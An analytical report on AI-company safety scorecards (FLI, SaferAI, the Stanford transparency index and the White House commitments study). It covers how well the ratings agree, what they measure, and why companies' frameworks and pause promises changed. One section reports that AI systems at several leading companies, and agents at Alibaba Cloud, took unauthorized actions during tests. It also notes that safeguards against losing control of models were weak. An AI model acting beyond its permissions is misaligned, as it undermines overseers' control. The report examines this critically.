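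This supports the view that the revised index does not fully explain the decline. The study may overstate the losses, though, because a new model gets no credit for older documentation unless its developer says the documentation still applies. It also covers only models with published weights, which excludes Anthropic's Claude, and has no indicators for dangerous abilities or safeguards.

### The White House commitments

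In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's framework, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting their models' limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

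The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. These scores are from a single date, so they can't show whether the two groups were moving apart.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, because the software company Palantir gets no credit in their text but full marks in their tables. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned credit. In the transparency index a year later, 8 of the 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because some did so in response to the index.

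Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the 16 received the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

The six Forum members are the same six companies that the Cambridge-led group scored in October 2023, but the 2023 and later scores measure different things. The first measures how well one document from each company matched a British list, and the second measures everything each company had published against American promises. This difference weakens the apparent upward convergence between the two sets of results, in which the average rose from 69% to 74% and the spread fell from 12 points to 6. Leaving out the four indicators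 on labelling, where all six companies got full marks, would lower the later average to 71% and remove most of the rise. The spread would still be narrower, but a yes-or-no score that rewards any reasonable step can make thorough and minimal efforts look alike.

Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the transparency index, which inspired the study's method. Agreement between the study and the index is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams would be.

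### Companies with no score from 2023

| Company | UK summit review, 2023 | Transparency index, 2023 | White House study, 2024 | FLI's fixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | Yes |

Only four companies appear in both the 2023 evidence and FLI's series. They are also the four that appear to converge upward in FLI's index when xAI and Z.ai are left out, so a baseline built from them favours that conclusion. Of the three sources, only the transparency index repeats its measurement of these four, and it records less openness among them in 2025 than in 2023.

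The missing companies, xAI and Z.ai, matter most for the spread because they are the two whose scores fell in FLI's index. The transparency index first rated xAI in 2025, when it tied for last place with 14 points, and Z.ai did not respond to the team's invitation. Without 2023 scores for them, there is no way to tell whether they were always far behind the leaders or dropped back while the leaders improved.

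## Whether the scorecards agree and whether they track conduct

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both published ratings on 17 July 2025. In its newsletter, FLI called SaferAI's findings similar to its own, with Anthropic first, OpenAI second and disappointing grades overall. Agreement makes both ratings more credible, but how much more depends on how closely the results match and how independent the graders are.

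### Similar rankings

Five companies appear in both sets of ratings.

| Company | FLI score | FLI rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 1 | 35% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 4 | 18% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 5 | 22% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For n companies it is

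ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n · (n² − 1)] = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

This and the other correlations between AI scorecards below are calculated from the published scores. A value of 0.7 is fairly high, but with only five companies, a random ranking would match FLI's at least this well about 12 percent of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). The agreement also comes entirely from the top two companies. Among the other three, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, the correlation is −0.5.

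FLI's December 2025 index and Stanford's transparency index from the same month have seven companies in common, and their scores for those companies have a correlation of 0.71. They differ most on xAI, which ranks fourth of the seven in FLI's index and last in Stanford's.

The scorecards' rankings reverse more sharply on individual topics. On AI Lab Watch in July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%. Five months later, the transparency index put Google ahead of xAI on risks and safeguards. Stein-Perlman also gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous AI, compared with 14% for Anthropic and 0% for OpenAI. On FLI's nearest equivalent, Existential Safety, Anthropic was ahead of Google DeepMind in both the first and latest editions.

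### Opposite directions

The scorecards agree much less on whether companies are improving than on how they rank, and improvement matters more for convergence. Two graders could rank companies identically every year yet disagree about whether the companies were getting better or worse.

| Company | FLI, December 2024 to July 2025 | SaferAI, October 2024 to July 2025 | FLI, December 2024 to December 2025 | Transparency index, May 2024 to December 2025 |
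|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.51 | Down | +0.54 | −5 |
| Google DeepMind | +0.21 | Down | +0.53 | −6 |
| OpenAI | +0.78 | Not down | +0.99 | −14 |
| Meta | +0.41 | Up, from 14% to 22% | +0.45 | −29 |
| xAI | +0.48 | Up, from 0% to 18% | +0.42 | Not rated in 2024 |

The directions in the SaferAI column come from TIME, which reported that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had declined since the first round. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) summarised the FLI and SaferAI reports as showing that developers were generally improving, which fits FLI's scores better than SaferAI's.

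Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that Anthropic's score fell partly because the company changed its policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models. The new policy no longer promised to defend models that capable against insider threats. But SaferAI also told TIME that changes to its own method explained some of the differences in scores.

FLI's safety framework grades make the disagreement more surprising. In July 2025, FLI gave its reviewers SaferAI's assessment to work from, yet they graded Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks higher than FLI's panel had in 2024. Since FLI and SaferAI had much the same evidence in 2025, a likely explanation is that they used different methods in 2024 and therefore had different baselines.

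The transparency index's dates and scale differ even more from FLI's. Its earlier scores are from seven months before FLI's first edition, and the Stanford-led team revised the indicators before the later ones. The two scorecards reward different kinds of openness. OpenAI gained credit with FLI for publishing how its models should behave, but lost credit in the transparency index for not disclosing who supplies its computing power. Both judgements can be correct, but neither of the other repeated scorecards clearly confirms the rise in FLI's scores.

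### Shared evidence

The graders are not fully independent either. FLI uses work from the other three main graders, and nearly every grader starts from what companies publish.

```
Companies' own publications
  |
  |--> SaferAI ratings ----- indicators, evidence ---> FLI: Safety Frameworks
  |
  |--> AI Lab Watch -------- list of research -------> FLI: Existential Safety
  |
  |--> Transparency index -- 2024 only --------------> FLI: Transparency
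  |
  '--> FLI's own research ---------------------------> FLI: all six domains
```

For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) took AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research and added newer papers and companies that it doesn't cover. The Stanford centre that publishes the transparency index also publishes two of the safety benchmarks FLI uses in its Current Harms category. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports FLI's analysis of whistleblowing policies.

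This direct borrowing probably explains little of the agreement in rank. In late 2024, before FLI adopted SaferAI's indicators, the two organisations ranked the same five companies in the same order, except that xAI and Meta were swapped. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.9, and it was lower after FLI began using SaferAI's work. Leaving Safety Frameworks out of FLI's July 2026 grades doesn't change the order of the five companies.

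The companies' own publications are a bigger problem because they influence every scorecard. Suppose a company's score is the sum of its actual practice, its willingness to publish and an error specific to each grader. Let T, D and N be the variances of these three parts, and assume they are independent. Two graders' scores then have a correlation of

r = (T + D) / (T + D + N)

Suppose two graders score the same developers, and each grader's own random error contributes 0.16 to the variance of their scores. If differences in the developers' safety practices contribute another 0.64, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is the same if the 0.64 comes instead from differences in the developers' documents that are unrelated to practice, even though the scores then contain no information about practice. Agreement between graders who read the same documents is therefore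 weak evidence that either has measured safety.

### Scope, measurement and weight

ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance performance, also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies' scores for 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99, partly because creditworthiness is clearly defined as the probability of default.

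To explain the disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then estimated how each agency combines the categories into a total. This allowed them to split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** one agency includes an attribute, such as lobbying, that another leaves out (38 percent)
- **Measurement:** the agencies judge the same attribute by different indicators, such as staff turnover or court cases for labour practices (56 percent)
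- **Weight:** the agencies disagree about how much an attribute should count (6 percent)

Meta is a good company to apply this to because its rank differs most between FLI and SaferAI. Only a rough version is possible, since FLI publishes no scores for individual indicators, and the two organisations' most recent detailed results come from different dates. FLI placed Meta well below Google DeepMind in July 2026, whereas SaferAI's December 2025 ratings put Meta two points ahead of it.

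Much of this difference arises because SaferAI rates only safety frameworks, which are Meta's strongest area in FLI's index. Meta received a C- (1.7 points) for frameworks and averaged about 0.9 in the other five domains. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 points in FLI's overall score but by only about 0.3 on frameworks.

Google DeepMind's remaining lead on frameworks partly reflects how frameworks are measured. SaferAI gave Meta far more credit than Google DeepMind for defining acceptable risk in words. FLI's reviewers also praised Meta's threat modelling, but criticised the company for leaving thresholds undisclosed and narrowing the range of risks its framework covers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, whereas FLI's reviewers can mark down a commitment they find inadequate.

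Weighting could also matter, because SaferAI's totals for the two companies are close. Meta's lead comes from risk analysis, which counts for a quarter of the total. If it counted for about a tenth, they would be roughly level. Scope seems to matter most in Meta's case, whereas measurement was the largest source of disagreement between ESG ratings.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This rater effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores. FLI's reviewers could show the same tendency, which might help explain why Anthropic led five of six domains in July 2026. But Anthropic may also be better than its competitors in most areas, and outsiders can't separate the two explanations without the reviewers' individual grades. FLI limits the risk somewhat by assigning reviewers only the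 domains they know.

More disclosure may not make the scorecards agree. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) cites research in which greater disclosure increased disagreement between ESG rating agencies because they interpreted the same outcomes differently. Relying on a single agency doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites evidence that an agency's updates and changes in weighting can alter scores it has already reported.

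Despite all this, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) conclude that ESG ratings contain useful information, especially about how ESG performance relates to stock returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. The same argument applies to AI scorecards, but Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon warn that mixed signals from disagreeing ratings weaken companies' incentives to improve. In July 2025, for example, FLI's scorecard indicated that Google DeepMind was getting better, while SaferAI's indicated that it was getting worse.

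### Grades and conduct

FLI's index offers a limited check on whether good policies accompany good outcomes. Its Current Harms domain covers benchmark results and incidents, while the other five domains depend more on policies, research and disclosures. Across the nine companies in July 2026, the rank correlation between the Current Harms grade and the average of the other five is about 0.73. This is some evidence that the grades track outcomes, although the rater effect could contribute to the correlation. Meta is a clear exception, ranking fourth in the other domains but tying for sixth on Current Harms, and so are Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which do better on Current Harms than elsewhere.

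Whistleblowing allows a more direct comparison between policy and behaviour. FLI's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud each had a record inconsistent with their policy. For example, Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four companies with the highest grades in FLI's latest index, each disclosed or confirmed in 2026 that their AI systems had taken unauthorized actions during tests. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so anything that emerged later could not affect those grades.

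One reading is that a high grade doesn't mean a company has its systems under control. FLI's own results support this. Only one of its 37 indicators deals specifically with monitoring and controlling models during internal use. If all indicators in a domain counted equally, that one would make up about 4 percent of the overall score. None of the four companies scored above a D+ in Existential Safety, the domain that contains this indicator. Reviewers also noted that OpenAI finished some external testing only after a period of broad internal use. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against losing control of AI were badly underdeveloped.

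The other reading is that careful companies find and report more problems. The number of reported incidents depends on how many tests a company runs, how often its systems misbehave and how often it tells the public. A company that runs 100 tests, sees unauthorized actions in 2 percent of them and reports 90 percent of those would report 1.8 incidents on average. One that runs 20 tests, sees such actions in 10 percent of them and reports 20 percent of those would report 0.4. The second company's systems take unauthorized actions five times as often, but it reports fewer than a quarter as many incidents.

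Alibaba Cloud's case gives this reading some support. FLI lists an incident in which the company's AI agents acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly. They also credited the company with being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave. Five of the nine companies, including Alibaba Cloud, have a known incident of this general kind, and they rank first, second, third, fourth and sixth. Only one of the 126 possible groups of five would rank higher, so the link between high grades and known incidents is unlikely to be a coincidence.

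Disclosure doesn't explain everything, however. A company that only confirms what outsiders discovered deserves less credit for openness. The leading companies also have more capable models, which can do more when they exceed their instructions, so these companies would have more incidents even if every company were equally careful and open.

Both readings can be true. The incidents show that even the highest-graded companies didn't fully control their systems, which is good reason not to treat a C+ as a sign of adequate control. eWeek also cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. But the incidents give little reason to reverse the rankings, because they don't show that companies with lower grades have better control. Those companies may test less or keep quiet about incidents.

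### Objections from companies and others

Mistral complained that the framework doesn't suit its approach. NDTV reports that FLI's Max Tegmark replied that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey. His reply explains why FLI lacked information but doesn't address whether the criteria are fair to open models.

Some criteria are clearly harder to meet for a company that lets anyone download its models. One of FLI's indicators is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards through further training, and Mistral cannot enforce this on a model that someone else is running. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues faced the same problem in 2023, when Meta lost points on protecting model weights and preventing misuse. They connected this to the dispute over open models and noted the British government's view that open access to low-risk models can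 improve understanding of safety. The lower score is fair if losing control over a released model is a real risk, which the two sides dispute.

However, openness can't explain most of Mistral's result. It doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has neither. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and each received a C- for Current Harms, while Mistral got an F. Giving Mistral the same C- would raise its overall score from 0.33 to at most 0.61, which is still an F. Openness can be an advantage on other scorecards. In Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index, developers of open models outscored the others in every domain.

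Google DeepMind objected that the July 2025 ratings from FLI and SaferAI left out some of its safety work. Campos agreed that Google does some good safety research but said that it makes few solid commitments, and he called its release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". I think Google DeepMind's objection is stronger against SaferAI, which excludes research by design, than against FLI, which counts it.

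A related complaint is that the scores are subjective. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but for each of their 780 scores they publish the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company can therefore dispute a specific score. Challenging one of FLI's grades is harder because the individual reviewers' grades are confidential.

FLI's advocacy raises a different concern. In July 2025, the news article *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* described FLI as a non-profit that campaigns for safer use of advanced technology. FLI's index now has one indicator for whether a company endorses FLI's superintelligence statement and another for whether it answers FLI's survey.

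FLI's main safeguard is its panel of outside reviewers, who it says were chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But FLI selects both the reviewers and the indicators, and one reviewer leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The article reports that an "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin allows FLI to operate independently. That may protect it from donor pressure, but it doesn't make FLI neutral about AI policy.

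The two indicators probably have little effect on the scores. If all ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain counted equally, these two together could change a company's overall score by at most 0.14 points, well below Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. The survey indicator is more likely to affect the spread, because in July 2026 the five highest-scoring companies answered the survey and the other four did not.

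## Other causes of a shared trend

FLI's scores rose between 2024 and 2026, mainly in Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing. Some of that rise was probably real, since five of the six companies in the fixed panel now publish a safety framework, up from only Anthropic in October 2023. Anthropic takes this change as evidence of its influence, but companies can also change together because they are similar or because something outside the industry pushed them all.

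### The reflection problem

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they study schools. A teenager might drop out because classmates are dropping out, because the school's pupils come from similar families, or because the pupils share the same bad teachers. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) showed that such explanations are hard to tell apart using only data on what people did, which he called the reflection problem.

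Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares explaining a shared trend to watching a person and their reflection in a mirror. The two move at almost the same time, and an observer who knows nothing about optics or human behaviour can't tell, however long they watch, whether one moves the other or something else moves both.

AI companies sometimes make similar changes at nearly the same time. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development. One company may have prompted the other, or both may have reacted to how fast their models were improving.

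In Manski's simplest equation, a person's behaviour depends on the group's average behaviour and on the person's own characteristics. With a term added here for outside pressure, a version for AI companies is

yᵢ = β·m + γ·zᵢ + δ·w + uᵢ

Here yᵢ is the quality of company i's safety practice, and m is the group average. β measures how strongly companies follow that average. zᵢ stands for the company's own characteristics, such as how capable its models are, and w for pressure on every company, such as a law. γ and δ measure how strongly zᵢ and w affect yᵢ, and uᵢ covers everything else.

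Averaging over all the companies, and assuming that the leftovers cancel out, gives

m = (γ·z̄ + δ·w) / (1 − β)

where z̄ is the average of the companies' characteristics and β is below 1.

The average score of FLI's fixed panel rose by 0.38 points. If β is 0, companies ignored one another, and changes in their own characteristics and in outside pressure produced the whole rise. If β is 0.5, those changes produced only 0.19 points, and mutual influence doubled it. If β is 0.8, they produced less than 0.08 points. The average is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which is correct. It also doesn't show how much of the rise came from companies' own characteristics and how much from outside pressure. Further editions of the index would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve either problem.

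Individual companies' scores help us detect influence between companies only if we know which competitors each company compares itself with. Manski showed that without this knowledge, we can't establish from data on behaviour that influence exists. Even with it, the method can fail when the same characteristics both define a group and directly affect behaviour. AI companies come close to this case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably watch each other closely because their models are the most capable, and greater capability is also a direct reason to test models more.

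Anthropic's claim is narrower than the equation, since it concerns the influence of one company rather than that of the group's average. Replacing m with Anthropic's own practice doesn't remove the problem, because Anthropic responds to outside pressure too. If it responds a few months sooner than its competitors, they will appear to follow it. We could use dates to settle the matter if we knew how long one company takes to influence another, but nobody knows this.

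Manski lists three kinds of evidence on social influence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, people's explanations of why they acted, and records of what they did. Scorecards are the third kind. Companies sometimes explain their actions in policy documents, though they may prefer to give flattering explanations.

### The order in which companies published frameworks

| Date | Event | What the timing fits |
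|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments to the White House | Government pressure before any framework existed |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP | Anthropic leading, or reacting first |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI describes a framework in development | Imitation, the July commitments or the coming UK summit |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version | The same three causes |
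| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | Imitation, or preparation for the Seoul summit |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies promise at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks | A common cause of every later framework |
| February 2025 | Meta and xAI publish frameworks | The Seoul promise, due that month |

Even the first framework had outside causes. In the original RSP, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework ARC Evals was developing and of emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US. It added that its measures for releasing its existing models overlapped substantially with what it had promised the White House in July.

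A month later Anthropic answered the British government's questions about its safety policies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company welcomed the government's support for such policies, said it would like all frontier developers to adopt them, and wrote that "this motivated" its own. "This" could refer to the wish to set an example or to the government's interest, and both may have mattered.

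OpenAI's documents are no clearer. In its update for the UK summit, OpenAI (2023) presented its work on frontier risk, including its planned framework, as progress on the White House commitments. Those commitments came before Anthropic's policy, but the update came five weeks after it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) then opened with a different reason, that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far short of what was needed. It came out 90 days after Anthropic's framework, and a gap that short could mean either that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic or that it had already started work on its own.

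Google DeepMind took eight months and published its framework four days before the Seoul pledge. It had told the British government in October 2023 that it was preparing one, so the idea can't have come from the pledge, though the company may have worked to finish the framework in time for the summit.

The case for a government cause is strongest for Meta and xAI. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Both companies published that month. If they had only been following Anthropic's example, they could have published in any of the previous 16 months. However, Z.ai made the same promise and still has no framework.

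Anthropic could have influenced Meta indirectly, by showing governments what to ask for. When it revised the RSP in October 2024, Anthropic hoped that the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies and inform regulators. But it also wrote that the policy helped it satisfy its White House and Seoul commitments, and that conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum had informed its choice of risks, so companies and governments were evidently all influencing one another.

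The race to the top is supposed to work through competition, so it matters why Meta published. If it did so because governments had extracted a promise, Anthropic's example may have helped shape that promise, but competition did not make Meta follow the example. Without a summit, a similar example might have had no effect on Meta.

### Where each cause should appear

Causes other than imitation should affect some parts of a company's practice more than others. The table matches each cause with the domains of FLI's index where its effects should appear first, and gives the approximate change in the fixed panel's average between December 2024 and July 2026.

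| Possible cause | Domain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example | Safety Frameworks | +1.3 |
| Laws and the EU code of practice | Safety Frameworks; Information Sharing | +1.3; +0.8 |
| The ratings themselves | Safety Frameworks; Information Sharing | +1.3; +0.8 |
| Incidents and lawsuits | Current Harms | −0.1 |
| More capable models | Risk Assessment | 0.0 |
| Customers | Current Harms | −0.1 |

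Three of these causes would lead us to expect gains in the domains where they occurred, so we can't distinguish between them from the domains alone. But the pattern of gains is evidence against any explanation that relies mainly on incidents, capabilities or customers.

**Laws** are another possible cause, and FLI's own account supports this. In July 2026, FLI observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The American laws it lists are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Signing the EU code also directly earns a company credit under Information Sharing.

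The timing gives less support to the idea that laws raised the scores. The EU published its code in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September. FLI had stopped collecting evidence for its second edition on 24 June 2025, and by then the panel's level had risen by 0.32 of the eventual 0.38 points. Companies could have been preparing for rules they expected, since the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024. But in the year the new rules were introduced, the level rose by less than 0.07. Laws therefore seem to explain the recent detail in frameworks better than they explain most of the rise in scores.

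Mistral also fits the legal explanation poorly. As the leading European developer, it has the most obvious reason to prepare for EU law, yet it has no framework and came last in July 2026, which FLI called "European dissonance". Its legal duties may be lighter than those of its American competitors, because the EU's strictest rules apply only to the most powerful models. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got some credit in this domain for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

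**Incidents and lawsuits** can raise or lower a grade, so their effect is harder to find in the scores. A company that adds protections after a lawsuit improves its practice, but the lawsuit also counts against it. In the Adam Raine case, the family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Google DeepMind faces suits connected with the chatbot company Character.ai, and one reviewer linked Meta's failures on children's safety to a jury finding of $375 million. Since 2024, the Current Harms grade has risen for OpenAI and fallen for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Protections for vulnerable users may have improved across companies without showing up in these grades, but the grades give no evidence of that.

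**More capable models** give companies reasons to add safeguards at about the same time. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's RSP requires stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two developers whose models reach that point in the same year would both need protection against the same misuse, even if neither had heard of the other's policy. This could explain the filters against bioweapon misuse that Anthropic cites as evidence that others adopted its approach.

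Capabilities can also lead governments to intervene. FLI reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, in some cases for less than $50 per run. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, days after its release. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. These events came too late to affect FLI's July grades, but they could make both companies look more cautious in the next edition for reasons unrelated to a race to the top.

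Better models should lead to more testing, but the average grade for Risk Assessment has not changed since 2024. Developers could still be doing some extra testing that the grades don't show because reviewers' expectations have risen.

**Customers'** influence is clearest in military work, where it led companies to loosen earlier restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed bans on military uses of their models and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Demand from armed forces explains this more simply than any one company's example does. That demand didn't override every limit, since Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

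Evidence about business customers is scarce and mixed. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, gained a lot in the transparency index, but another company cited its business customers as a reason not to take part. Mistral told Axios that businesses using its open models can add the safety controls they need. If many customers prefer this, a developer can meet their demands without raising its own grade.

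### How companies respond to ratings

Max Tegmark of FLI believes the index is already changing companies' behaviour. He told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed to the growing number of companies that answer it. That growth suggests that more companies care about the index than before, though answering a survey is one of the easiest ways to respond to it.

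Research on environmental ratings offers better evidence that ratings can change behaviour. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies rated by KLD, an agency whose ratings help investors choose socially responsible firms. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to bring greater benefits.

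Badly rated companies may improve regardless of the rating, through regression to the mean or because their problems had already alarmed their managers. Chatterji and Toffel therefore studied what happened when KLD expanded the scope of its ratings. The companies had not caused the expansion, so the study was closer to an experiment than a simple comparison of companies before and after a bad rating. Poorly rated companies later improved their environmental performance more than others did, especially under the conditions the two researchers had predicted.

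Good ratings can have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that firms reduced their performance after receiving favourable ratings. If both effects occurred among AI companies, the weakest would improve and the strongest would decline, so a scorecard could by itself narrow the spread of scores. The average score would rise only if the gains at the bottom were larger than the losses at the top.

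FLI's record doesn't show this pattern. From the first edition to the latest, companies that started higher gained slightly more. Meta best fits Chatterji and Toffel's findings, because it started with the lowest score in the panel, took some fairly easy steps such as answering the survey, and improved in every edition. xAI also had a low score, but it stopped answering the survey and its score fell further. A bad grade may not affect a company that expects no benefit from a better one, and FLI's grades probably matter less to investors than KLD's did.

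The pattern of gains across domains fits an effect of ratings somewhat better. Scores rose most in the domains that depend on documents, and publishing a document is easier than changing who controls the company or solving an unsolved technical problem. In July 2026, FLI advised Z.ai to set up and publicise a whistleblowing policy, and advised OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding its safety advisory group. If ratings mainly produce easy improvements, Z.ai is more likely than OpenAI to have followed its advice by the next edition.

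Ratings can also affect unrated companies. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes research by Sharkey and Bromley, who tracked toxic emissions at companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and at others that stayed unrated. Being rated changed a company's behaviour whatever rating it received. Both rated and unrated companies also changed their behaviour when more of their peers had ratings.

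This result makes the influence of ratings hard to separate from the influence of a leader. If Google DeepMind improves a policy after FLI praises Anthropic's version, it is following Anthropic's practice, but it might never have done so without the published comparison. Sharkey and Bromley measured pounds of emissions instead of the next rating. Studies that use FLI's scores lack that advantage, because an AI company that learns what FLI's reviewers reward can raise its score without becoming any safer.

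### Weakened promises to pause

The same problem arises when companies do less than before. One of FLI's reviewers wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The order of events isn't enough to show that Anthropic caused the frameworks' decline or their earlier spread. For the decline, though, it can rule out some explanations.

| Company | First framework | When it weakened its promise |
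|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 |
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Between then and 3 June 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Between October 2025 and 3 June 2026 |

FLI gives no dates for Google DeepMind or Meta, so the table shows the periods in which the changes must have happened. Both periods end when FLI stopped collecting evidence. Meta's period begins in October 2025 because the framework that SaferAI assessed that month still contained a promise to stop development if Meta could not reduce a risk enough.

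Anthropic made the plainest of these promises in 2023, when it committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. In the second version, from October 2024, it still promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But it said in the summary that it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, which leaves more room for temporary measures than the original wording did. Anthropic repeated the general promise in March 2025 and dropped its commitment to pause in the third version. One of FLI's reviewers wrote that only a "consideration" of pausing remains, and that even this depends on competitors.

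OpenAI changed its policy ten months before Anthropic published the third version of its own. FLI's reviewers object that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the changes included stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risk. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can set a stricter standard and also give itself more ways to avoid meeting it.

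According to one reviewer, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. The provision that lets it compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models was in place by October 2025, when SaferAI assessed its framework, so it came before the third version of Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 came too late to have caused OpenAI's competitor clause or Google DeepMind's. It could have influenced Meta, whose change may have come before or after it. The reviewer may also have meant that the retreat made every company's framework less credible, but the dates don't show whether it did.

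OpenAI could equally have influenced Anthropic, which says some of its old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them. But Anthropic already had its own competitor exception before 2026. If that exception dates from the October 2024 rewrite, it came six months before OpenAI's clause, and Anthropic may have led the others in this direction.

The first RSP had taken the opposite position. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not use other companies' language models as a baseline when judging the danger of its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It argued that another company's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. Google DeepMind's provision allows roughly the comparison that this footnote ruled out. Competitors that adopted Anthropic's general idea of a framework did not adopt this rule, and Anthropic moved away from it.

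A common cause could also explain the retreats. A promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is remote, and in 2023 Anthropic expected its commitments for the next level of models to become difficult constraints within a year or two. As several companies' models approached the levels where such commitments would apply, each company had the same reason to reconsider, whether or not the others did. Consistent with this explanation, the companies that retreated had very capable models, but they also had the most specific promises to weaken.

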